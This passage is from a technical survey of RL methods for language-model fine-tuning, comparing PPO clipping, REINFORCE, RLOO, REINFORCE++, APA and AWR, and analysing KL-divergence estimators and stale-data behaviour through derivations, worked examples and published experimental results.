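Tuning may explain the conflict. Schulman and colleagues varied only the clip and penalty settings, so their unclipped runs used settings chosen for other methods. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings for the unclipped version, including which code-level changes to use. Their learning rates for it were four to eight times lower than those for full PPO. This suggests that small enough steps can provide much of the clip's benefit, though other settings also changed. If so, the clip makes larger steps tolerable, and a comparison that removes it without retuning the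 learning rate will overstate its importance.

Tighter control of the policy helped in some of these experiments. Wang and colleagues' Truly PPO applies a KL penalty only when the divergence exceeds a threshold and the token's surrogate has improved. It averaged 4,085 on Walker2d against PPO's 3,276, and 3,264 on Hopper against 2,849. On Swimmer it did slightly worse, at 94 against 100.

The surrogate may be unreliable even when the policy stays near the sampler. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the surrogate with the true reward, estimated from a million state-action pairs per point. The two roughly agreed early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more data per update, TRPO's surrogate became accurate again, but PPO's update direction still led to lower true reward. Gradients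 from the usual 2,000 or so samples correlated poorly, and sometimes not at all, with a gradient from ten million. Much of that error comes from sampling noise, which changing the clip range can't remove.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. These robot policies were small networks trained from scratch to output continuous actions. RLHF starts from a capable model that chooses among discrete tokens, and it usually takes only a few gradient steps per batch.

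### Varying the clip in RLHF

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, ran the equivalent tests on a language model. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on a million instructions, and trained it with PPO against a learned reward model. The prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 queries designed to test harmlessness. They changed one component of PPO at a time and tracked the reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, the length of responses, and perplexity (which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own text).

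"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models" found that changing the clip value had little effect on the results and that clipping stabilised training less well than a KL constraint. It lists the clip under "secondary tricks". The KL constraint in its main experiments was a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, subtracted from the reward with a weight of 0.05, whereas PPO-penalty penalises divergence from the sampler. The paper calls the constraint critical to stability and includes it in PPO-max, the recipe it recommends.

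The effect may well have been weak because the ratios hardly moved from 1. Each batch held 128 responses and each gradient step used 32, so one pass over the batch took only four steps, at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. A clip fraction near zero would confirm this. If so, the finding might not hold for training with larger steps or staler data, where more ratios reach the ends of the clipping interval.

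The clip also isn't designed to prevent the failure they were trying to avoid. In their basic PPO runs, the learned reward kept rising while human and GPT-4 evaluators saw no matching improvement, because the policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated. This drift builds up over many batches, but PPO's ratio resets to 1 at the start of each batch. A token that becomes 20% more likely with every batch never leaves the clip range, yet after ten batches it is about six times as likely as at the start. The penalty for diverging from the reference policy does measure that cumulative change.

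Results on robots do not fully carry over to RLHF. Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed reward scaling, among other changes, to reach its best scores, but Zheng and colleagues saw much the same training curves with and without it. Zheng and colleagues tested a single model size on a subset of the data and stopped runs once they could compare the methods, so their results are better evidence about stability than about final quality. Still, if the clip value makes so little difference in RLHF, the clip may not be needed there at all, and REINFORCE and RLOO train without it.

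## RLHF without clipping in REINFORCE and RLOO

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the plain policy gradient written as a loss. For a sampled response $y$ to prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-A\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The advantage is a fixed number, so a descent step on this loss moves the parameters along $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The sampler's probability appears nowhere, which leaves no ratio to clip. The gradient weight is therefore $A$ however far the trainer has moved since it sampled the data. In the six standard cases, next to PPO's weights from the previous section:

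| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$, REINFORCE | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $A=+1$, PPO | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| $A=-1$, REINFORCE | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $A=-1$, PPO | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |

The two losses have the same gradient only at $r=1$. When a good token's probability has halved ($r=0.5$), REINFORCE pushes it back up at full strength, while PPO pushes at half strength. REINFORCE also keeps pushing down a bad token whose probability has halved, which is harmless for a step or two but dangerous for longer.

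### A worked batch for RLOO

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) is this loss with the leave-one-out baseline. It treats the whole response as a single action, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. Lambert, in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*, writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLOO}}=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

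Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt, and the scores below already include the KL penalty.

| Response | Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.27 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.53 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 1.20 | −2.00 |

The third response has a positive reward but a negative advantage, because the other three have a higher average reward. Advantages under this baseline always sum to zero, so any group with unequal rewards contains at least one response whose probability the update pushes down.

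*Back to Basics* points out that with two responses, the loss reduces to half the difference in their rewards times the difference in their log-probabilities. The update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one with equal weight, and a pair with nearly equal rewards has little effect.

Without a critic, RLOO keeps three models in memory (policy, reference and reward model) where PPO usually keeps four.

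### The argument that RLHF is nearly on-policy

In 2024, when PPO was the default for RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* that RLHF doesn't have the problem PPO solves. PPO was developed for settings where a randomly initialised policy receives large, noisy updates, whereas RLHF starts from a fine-tuned language model that already produces reasonable text. They found that, after the first token of a response, a fine-tuned Llama with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens put about 60% of the probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. With so few realistic choices at each step, they expected gradients to have low variance and destructive updates to be rare.

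Concentrated probability also limits ratios directly. A token that the sampler gave probability 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1.11, which is inside PPO's usual clip range. The limit is much higher for rare tokens, and any token's ratio can still fall below that range.

Their experiments used TL;DR, where the model summarises Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They trained Pythia-6.9B on both datasets and Llama-7B on the dialogues, always with a learned reward model. Every method took two gradient steps per batch. Across all three pairings of model and dataset, PPO's clip was active on average less than 5% of the time per batch. The clip can't be active at the first step, because every ratio is still 1, so if the average covers both steps, the share at the second could be nearly 10%, which is still low.

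In the ablation with Llama-7B on the dialogues, Ahmadian and colleagues switched off PPO's clip and a similar clip on the critic's loss, then also removed the ratio. With $\lambda=1$ in the advantage estimator, this turns PPO into a plain policy gradient with a critic as its baseline. The training-reward curves hardly changed, and if anything the run without the clip did slightly better. In a separate test, they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and reward increased at each step despite the added variance. This supports their claim that variance is not the main difficulty in RLHF.

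They then compared complete methods. GPT-4 judged the outputs against reference summaries on TL;DR and against the human-preferred responses on the dialogues, which gave these win rates in per cent:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
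| Plain policy gradient with critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beats PPO in every comparison, by 32 points in the last column. Dropping the clip is a poor explanation for this, because RLOO also replaces the critic and averages over several responses per prompt, and the ablation found almost no effect from the clip itself. The 32-point gap also looks suspicious because PPO's responses on the Llama dialogues averaged 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged 60.6. The judge had to pick the more helpful response, and very short answers will usually lose. PPO may have converged to a bad solution in that run.

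The clip ablation is the more informative result, and it agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found when they varied the clip value. Both groups took only a few small steps on each batch.

### Where near on-policy training ends

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the age of the data directly. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR against a learned reward model, and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each round they generated $N$ minibatches from the policy, then took one gradient step on each. At $N=1$ every step was on-policy, and at $N=64$ the last step of each round used data from 63 updates earlier.

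PPO's win rate was about the same at $N=1$ and $N=2$ and declined as $N$ grew further. The TL;DR runs in *Back to Basics* sampled 512 responses and split them into two steps of 256, so $N=2$. The evidence that RLHF can do without the clip therefore comes from the range where staleness hardly matters.

The clip did not help much at larger $N$ either. PPO and RLOO both lost a great deal of performance, even though Noukhovitch and colleagues had modified RLOO to cope better with stale data. Online DPO, which has the reward model rank two responses and trains on the difference between their log-ratios to the reference policy, held up best. PPO had the same trade-off between win rate and drift from the starting model at every $N$, but it moved along that curve more slowly with stale data, which explains part of its drop in performance. PPO also did better than RLOO at $N=1$, the reverse of their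 ranking in the table above, so which method does better on fresh data probably depends on the set-up.

Stale data has since become more common because training pipelines are increasingly asynchronous (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). *GAC* (2026) tested clipped GRPO on stale data in training for reasoning benchmarks, which measure accuracy rather than human preference. GRPO got steadily worse as staleness increased, and it collapsed at a staleness of 32. A small learning rate does not remove the need for a trust region, as Qi and colleagues found (covered in the section on DPPO).

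### Negative advantages on stale data

On fresh data, a bad response that becomes a tenth as likely is sampled a tenth as often, so its average contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion. The probability ratio would have the same effect on a stored batch. REINFORCE has no ratio, so it keeps pushing the response's probability down with the same weight on every pass over the batch.

For a token with $A=-1$, the loss is $\log\pi_\theta$, which equals −0.9 at a probability of 0.4, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and has no lower limit. Its derivative with respect to the token's own logit is $1-\pi_\theta$, which approaches 1 as the token's probability approaches 0, so each further step lowers the logit by almost the same amount. For a token with positive advantage, the same factor approaches 0 as the probability nears 1, so the updates shrink toward zero on their own. The unclipped ratio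 surrogate avoids the unbounded loss because its loss on the token with $A=-1$ is $r$, which cannot fall below zero.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give the expected version. If the sampler $\mu$ generated the data and rewards are +1 or −1, REINFORCE without a baseline maximises

$$\sum_{y:\,R=+1}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\;-\sum_{y:\,R=-1}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

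Maximising the first sum makes the trainer imitate the sampler's good responses. The second sum lets the objective grow without limit as the probability of any one bad response approaches zero.

Sampling from $\mu$ also changes the effect of the baseline. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged assumes that responses come from $\pi_\theta$. When they come from $\mu$, subtracting a baseline $c$ adds $c\,D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ to the objective, up to a constant. A positive baseline therefore rewards moving $\pi_\theta$ away from $\mu$, and a negative one penalises it. In general, the baseline guarantees stability only if it is no higher than the lowest reward, so that no advantage is negative. With rewards of ±1 and a baseline of −1, incorrect responses have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the update.

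Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with rewards from an answer checker. They generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems and trained on all of them in one pass, without resampling, a baseline or a KL penalty. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs did not state an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside the clip range and stopped contributing to the gradient.

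TOPR, the paper's own method, keeps REINFORCE's weight of $A$ for good responses and uses $\min(r,1)A$ for bad ones, where $r$ is the ratio for the whole response. In the running example, the bad token's weights are −0.5, −1 and −1. TOPR kept improving throughout the pass. Using the full weight $rA$ for every response worked equally well in the same set-up, but gradients grew as the data aged, and only a cap on the overall gradient size limited them. With a looser cap and 60% of the data negative, the full-ratio version ended with 31% bad solutions, compared with 12% for the untrained model.

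A collapse after roughly 120,000 stored responses means that REINFORCE is safe only for a limited number of steps on old data, and nothing in its loss enforces that limit. But this setting is much harsher than ordinary RLHF, which resamples often and penalises drift from the reference policy, so the collapse doesn't show that RLOO is unsafe with two steps per batch.

### REINFORCE++ and later critic-free methods

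Since 2025, some work on critic-free RLHF has kept the clip and some has dropped it. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's clipped objective despite its name and removes only the critic. Its basic version samples one response per prompt. For each token, it takes the reward minus the KL penalties from that token onwards, subtracts the batch mean, and divides by the batch standard deviation. Because a batch typically holds at least 1,024 responses, this mean and standard deviation are much steadier than those GRPO computes from a group of four or eight.

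The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. A leave-one-out baseline cancels this offset, but a batch-wide mean leaves it in the advantage as noise. A second version of REINFORCE++, intended for several responses per prompt, subtracts each prompt's group mean before normalising over the batch.

In the learned-reward experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model built from about 700,000 preference pairs. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, GRPO 46.8 and RLOO 44.6. GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster during training, which they took as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. With checker rewards, on mathematics problems where the model could use Python, the group-mean version of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.1, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. These comparisons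 are evidence about how to compute advantages, but none isolates the clip, so they don't show whether REINFORCE++ needed to keep it.

*PS-PPO* (2026) also presents its critic-free method for RLHF as a form of PPO. Other papers still use the unclipped loss. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied RLOO to a learned reward without a ratio or clipping, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline to train under safety constraints. The version of RLOO in an overview, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), samples a new group of responses before each update, so it stays on-policy as long as the generation and training software compute the same probabilities.

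A policy often assigns different probabilities to the same response in training and in inference. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), which used RLOO to train a search agent, corrected for this mismatch by putting a response-level importance weight back into the loss. The reward was 1 if a language model judged the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. The paper also discarded some of the negative responses and reports that this stabilised training.

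*Command A* (2025) describes a different loss, which Cohere used for its Command A model. It subtracts a KL penalty from each of two responses' rewards, then squares the difference between the results. The rewards can come from a reward model or a checker. The loss uses neither a ratio nor a clip, and with fresh data its gradient is equivalent to RLOO's. Because the loss is a square, it has a lower bound, which REINFORCE's lacks. The penalty depends on the current policy's probabilities, so as a bad response becomes rarer, its penalised reward rises until it equals the other response's and the gradient reaches zero.

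## Squared error on log-probabilities in Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a token-level squared loss for RLHF. They considered PPO unstable and sample-inefficient. Their method, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), uses the advantage to compute a target probability for each token, then trains the model towards it with a squared error on log-probabilities. Unlike PPO, APA has no clip and no ratio of the model's probabilities to the sampler's.

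### From improvement at one prefix to a squared loss

The derivation starts with a single prefix $s$. Among all next-token distributions $\pi$, it looks for the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]-\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage under the sampler and $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy. The solution is an *exponential target policy*:

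$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Taking the logarithm gives $\log\pi^*=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+A/\lambda-\log Z$, and solving this for $A$ turns the objective into $\lambda\log Z(s)-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. The target multiplies each token's reference probability by $e^{A/\lambda}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one.

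A language model can't set the distribution at every prefix independently, so training has to move it towards $\pi^*$. Zhu and colleagues measure the remaining distance by the squared difference $(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi^*)^2$. Computing $Z$ would take the advantage of every token in the vocabulary, while the data usually contain one sampled token per prefix, so they set $Z=1$. Write $\ell_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$ for the log-ratio to the reference policy. Averaged over the sampler's tokens, the loss is

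$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,y_t)\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\ell_t-\frac{A_t}{\lambda}\Big)^2\Big].$$

### The advantage as a target

Differentiating the loss gives $2(\ell_t-A_t/\lambda)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, so the gradient weight in a descent step is proportional to $A_t/\lambda-\ell_t$. The six standard cases below use $\lambda=1$ and ratios against the reference policy instead of the sampler.

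| | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=0.5$ | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=1$ | $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$ | +1.69 | +1 | +0.59 |
| $A=-1$ | −0.31 | −1 | −1.41 |

PPO's gradient weight either has the sign of the advantage or is zero. In APA the advantage sets a target log-ratio of $A/\lambda$, and the update moves the token towards it from either side. With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of +1 gives a target ratio of $e^1\approx2.72$. If the token's ratio has already reached 4, its weight is −0.39, and the update lowers the probability of a token that did better than expected. An advantage of −1 gives a target ratio of 0.37, so a token whose ratio has fallen to 0.2 has a weight of +0.61, and the update raises its probability even though it did worse than expected. The weight passes smoothly through zero at the target, whereas PPO's weight drops abruptly to zero when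 the clip takes effect.

PPO's clip doesn't account for slow drift over many batches, but APA's loss does, because its log-ratio accumulates over the whole run. But APA's loss doesn't measure the policy's distance from the sampler, so APA has no trust region in TRPO's sense and relies on small steps and fresh data to keep the advantages accurate.

With $\lambda=0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the pull towards the reference policy is weak. An advantage of 1 has a target ratio of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. If the table is rescaled so that the middle column stays at ±1, the top row becomes 1.07, 1 and 0.96 and the bottom row becomes −0.93, −1 and −1.04. For advantages of this size, APA is close to REINFORCE, whose weights don't depend on the ratio.

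### Dropping the normaliser

Zhu and colleagues justify $Z=1$ with a Taylor expansion. The approximation $e^{A/\lambda}\approx1+A/\lambda$ holds for small $A/\lambda$, and the average of $A/\lambda$ over the reference policy is near zero when the sampler and reference are close. They add that the policy changes slowly at their learning rate.

The expansion is accurate only when $A/\lambda$ is well below 1, so it becomes less accurate as $\lambda$ shrinks. For example, if a token has reference probability 0.4 and advantage +1, and every other token has advantage −0.67, the average advantage is zero and $Z$ is 1.003 at $\lambda=10$. At $\lambda=1$, $Z$ is 1.40 and the correct target probability is 0.78, but setting $Z=1$ gives $0.4\times2.72=1.09$, which is too large to be a probability. At $\lambda=0.1$, $Z$ is about 8,800.

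The error from approximating the normaliser affects the gradient less than the target. With the exact normaliser, the weight would be proportional to $A_t/\lambda-\ell_t-\log Z(s_t)$. Since $\log Z(s_t)$ depends only on the prefix, it acts as a baseline and, on fresh data, contributes zero to the gradient in expectation.

It does matter on stale data. Suppose a prefix allows two tokens, each with reference probability 0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0, and let $\lambda=0.5$. The best policy gives the better token a probability of 0.88. If all the data come from the reference policy, the advantages are ±0.5 and APA's loss is smallest at 0.83. If the trainer draws new samples from the current policy before every step, the updates settle at 0.88, where the two tokens' log-probability gradients have equal weight and cancel on average.

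This example also shows a limit of the paper's main theorem, which states that the loss has its minimum at $\pi^*$ on every token the sampler can produce. The proof assumes that $Z$ is exactly 1 and that the model can represent $\pi^*$. It also treats the advantages as fixed, while in training they change with every batch.

### REINFORCE plus a squared penalty

Multiplying the loss by $\lambda/2$ and expanding the square shows what APA has in common with the previous section's methods:

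$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\ell_t-\frac{A_t}{\lambda}\Big)^2=-A_t\,\ell_t+\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\ell_t^2+\frac{A_t^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, the first term has the same gradient as the REINFORCE loss. The last term is constant. The middle term penalises distance from the reference policy and gives the loss a lower bound, which the REINFORCE loss lacks for negative advantages. With $A=-1$, the loss stops pushing the ratio down at 0.37 if $\lambda=1$, but only at about 0.00005 if $\lambda=0.1$, where the bound offers little protection.

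The penalty $\tfrac12\ell^2$ is one of three estimators of the KL divergence popularised by a blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. All three use the trainer's own samples to estimate $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$:

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

$k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the KL divergence when averaged over fresh samples. The term that $k_3$ adds to $k_1$ has mean zero and usually reduces the noise. $k_2$ is biased, though only slightly when the policies are close. RLHF with PPO subtracts $k_1$ from the reward and treats $k_1$ as a constant. GRPO adds $k_3$ to the loss and differentiates through it.

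Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on the parameters both through $\ell$ and through the tokens the policy samples, but automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts only for the dependence through $\ell$. The full gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, and the estimators compare with it as follows.

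- $\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. As a loss, $k_1$ adds noise and no regularisation.
- $\nabla k_2=\ell\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is correct on average even though the value of $k_2$ is not.
- $\nabla k_3=(1-e^{-\ell})\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with its arguments swapped.

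The next table gives the gradient weight that each penalty contributes to a sampled token in an ascent step.

| $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ as loss | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $k_2$ as loss | +4.61 | +0.69 | 0 | −0.41 | −4.61 |
| $k_3$ as loss | +99 | +1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.99 |

$k_2$ and $k_3$ are almost interchangeable near a ratio of 1. Further out, $k_3$ corrects a token only weakly when it has become far too likely, and very strongly when it has become rare. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, therefore describe $k_3$ as a first-order approximation to $k_2$. They also prove that, on fresh data, $k_2$ as a loss has the same expected gradient as $k_1$ in the reward. They present this equivalence as new, though Tang and Munos had derived the correct gradient of $k_2$ four months earlier.

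APA's penalty therefore has the right gradient for a single token but an incomplete one for a whole response, because an early token also affects how far later tokens diverge from the reference policy. Tang and Munos show that a sum of token-level penalties misses this effect. When the penalty is part of the reward, an early token's advantage can include the penalties on later tokens.

### Does the estimator matter in training?

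Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a reward from a checker. Using $k_3$ as a loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest that the policies stayed so close that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence. These two models started far apart, and $k_3$ made little progress. The correct token-level gradient worked, and taking later tokens into account worked better.

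Liu and colleagues compared the estimators in GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with fresh data and a checker that scored answers and format. With $k_1$ as a loss, training looked almost the same as with no penalty. $k_2$ kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did, and its rewards varied less.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing $k_1$ and $k_3$ each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO on mathematics, again with a checker. $k_1$ in the loss made several runs unstable, which is compatible with Liu and colleagues' result, since pure noise may or may not do visible harm. $k_3$ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, and $k_1$ in the reward scored higher. For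 Qwen at a penalty weight of 0.05, the relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain.

Shah and colleagues did not test $k_2$, and their $k_1$ penalty covers the whole response, so the gain can't be credited to APA's token-level version. The gain does suggest that the usual choice in GRPO has a drawback even when training appears to be going well.

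Using $k_2$ as a loss is also no longer equivalent to using $k_1$ in the reward when the data are stale. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of $k_2$ then becomes biased too, though generally less than those of $k_1$ and $k_3$. Liu and colleagues recommend applying importance weights and PPO's clip to the penalty itself, but APA uses neither. Later regression methods, such as the one in Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), replace the reference policy with the sampler and treat the normaliser exactly, as the next section explains.

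### Advantage-weighted regression

Zhu and colleagues also compared APA with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed for simulated robots and animated characters. AWR maximises TRPO's surrogate under a limit on the KL divergence from the sampler. The solution is again an exponential target, $\pi^*\propto\mu\,e^{A/\lambda}$, but with the sampler where APA has the reference policy. AWR fits this target by minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which, with the normaliser dropped, gives

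$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,y_t)\sim\mu}\big[e^{A_t/\lambda}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

This is the ordinary loss for imitating text, with each token weighted by $e^{A/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$, the gradient weight is 2.72 for an advantage of +1 and 0.37 for an advantage of −1, whatever the probability ratio. Both weights are positive, so AWR also pushes up the probability of a token with negative advantage, though less strongly. The token becomes less likely only if stronger updates towards better tokens in the same context outweigh this push. A language model seldom samples the same long prefix twice, so this effect depends largely on the model generalising across similar contexts.

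Exponential weights are also sensitive to scale. Peng and colleagues capped the weights because very large ones could make gradients explode. At $\lambda=0.1$, an advantage of 1 would get a weight of about 22,000. Zhu and colleagues found that AWR's loss blew up at this setting, so they ran it with $\lambda=1$.

AWR's target starts from the latest sampler, so its changes compound. Suppose a token's advantage stays at +0.1 and $\lambda=1$. Before normalisation, each round of AWR multiplies the token's probability by 1.11, and ten rounds multiply it by 2.72. APA's target would stay at 1.11 times the reference probability.

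Zhu and colleagues also defend the squared error by claiming that, on nearly fresh data, it is always at least as large as the KL divergence from $\pi_\theta$ to the target. The claim is false, and their proof drops a square. If the policy puts almost all its probability on a token that the target gives 0.7, the KL divergence is about 0.36 and the average squared error is about 0.13. Their argument does show that the squared error is at least the *square* of the KL divergence, so driving the error to zero still drives the divergence to zero.

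### The 2023 experiments

Zhu and colleagues used learned reward models and language models of at most 7 billion parameters in all their experiments. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small and none of the training runs used long reasoning problems.

One experiment used questions from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, to train LLaMA-7B with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of the full weights. The settings were adjusted so that the methods reached similar KL divergences from the starting model. APA converged quickly to a higher reward than PPO or AWR, and AWR was unstable to some degree at every setting tried. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers using a reference answer, and favoured APA's outputs over those of PPO and the fine-tuned starting model.

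Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment then compared APA, PPO and AWR on Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues with three random seeds each. APA reached the highest reward at all three sizes. On the two smaller models, PPO's reward began to fall partway through training, while APA and AWR remained stable. APA's KL curves were as low as PPO's or lower, except at 6 billion parameters, where PPO stayed slightly closer to the starting model. PPO was also steadier at that size. On Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, APA needed $\lambda=1$ to remain stable. It still improved on the starting model, while PPO did not.

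PPO may have been a weak baseline. It ran with the default settings of trlX, an open-source RLHF library, including a controller that adjusts the weight of the KL penalty during training. Without that penalty, PPO on the 125-million-parameter model learned about as efficiently as APA and ended with a higher reward, but with a much larger KL divergence. With the controller, PPO's reward fell midway through training, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the penalty growing until it dominated the reward. That ablation used one seed, and they still saw some instability without the controller. Even so, much of APA's lead on the small models seems to come from how each method handled the KL penalty, and less from the clip.

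The training set-up was also unusual. For the dialogue runs, Zhu and colleagues updated only the last two layers of each model. They generated 64 responses at a time and made two passes over them in batches of 8, 2 or 1, depending on model size. Taken at face value, that is 16 to 128 noisy gradient steps on each set of responses, compared with two to four in the RLHF studies of the clip described earlier. The reward curves come from the same model that supplied the training signal, so higher reward could mean better answers or answers that exploit the reward model's errors, and the GPT-4 comparison is the only check that doesn't depend on that model.

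Comparing APA with REINFORCE, using a critic and the KL penalty in the reward, would have been more informative. The expanded square shows that the two methods' expected gradients on fresh data differ mainly in how they credit tokens for later divergence. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that a plain policy gradient with a critic beat PPO on the same kind of dialogues, so the squared error may contribute little to APA's improvement over PPO.

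APA did worst on offline data. Zhu and colleagues scored the existing responses in the dialogue dataset with the reward model and trained the two smaller Pythia models on them without generating new ones. APA's performance dropped markedly, while AWR did better than both APA and ILQL, an offline method based on Q-learning. None of the three gained much over the fine-tuned starting models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to coverage, since APA learns targets only for tokens in the dataset and has no guarantee on the text that the changed policy produces. The signs of the weights probably also contribute, because AWR only imitates its data, with varying strength, while APA also lowers the probability of bad responses, and some of that probability can move to text that nobody has scored.

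## Regression on log-ratios with stale data in REBEL, OAPL and KLPO

APA sets a target for each token without computing the normaliser, and measures change from a fixed reference policy. Later methods keep the squared error on log-probabilities, but most measure change from the sampler and handle the normaliser explicitly. Many also treat a whole response as one action. These losses suit stale data because the sampler's probability enters them only through a logarithm, so there is no importance weight to clip.

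### Three ways round the normaliser

For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$, which is the sum of its token log-ratios. The policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the sampler has the same exponential form as APA's target:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{(R(y)-c(x))/\beta},\qquad c(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

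Here $\beta$ has the same role as APA's $\lambda$, and $c(x)$ is the normaliser in units of reward. Taking logarithms gives one equation per response, $\beta\,\ell(y)=R(y)-c(x)$, which a model could fit by least squares if $c(x)$ were known. But $c(x)$ depends on the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over every possible response, and at small $\beta$ a few rare, high-reward responses dominate that average.

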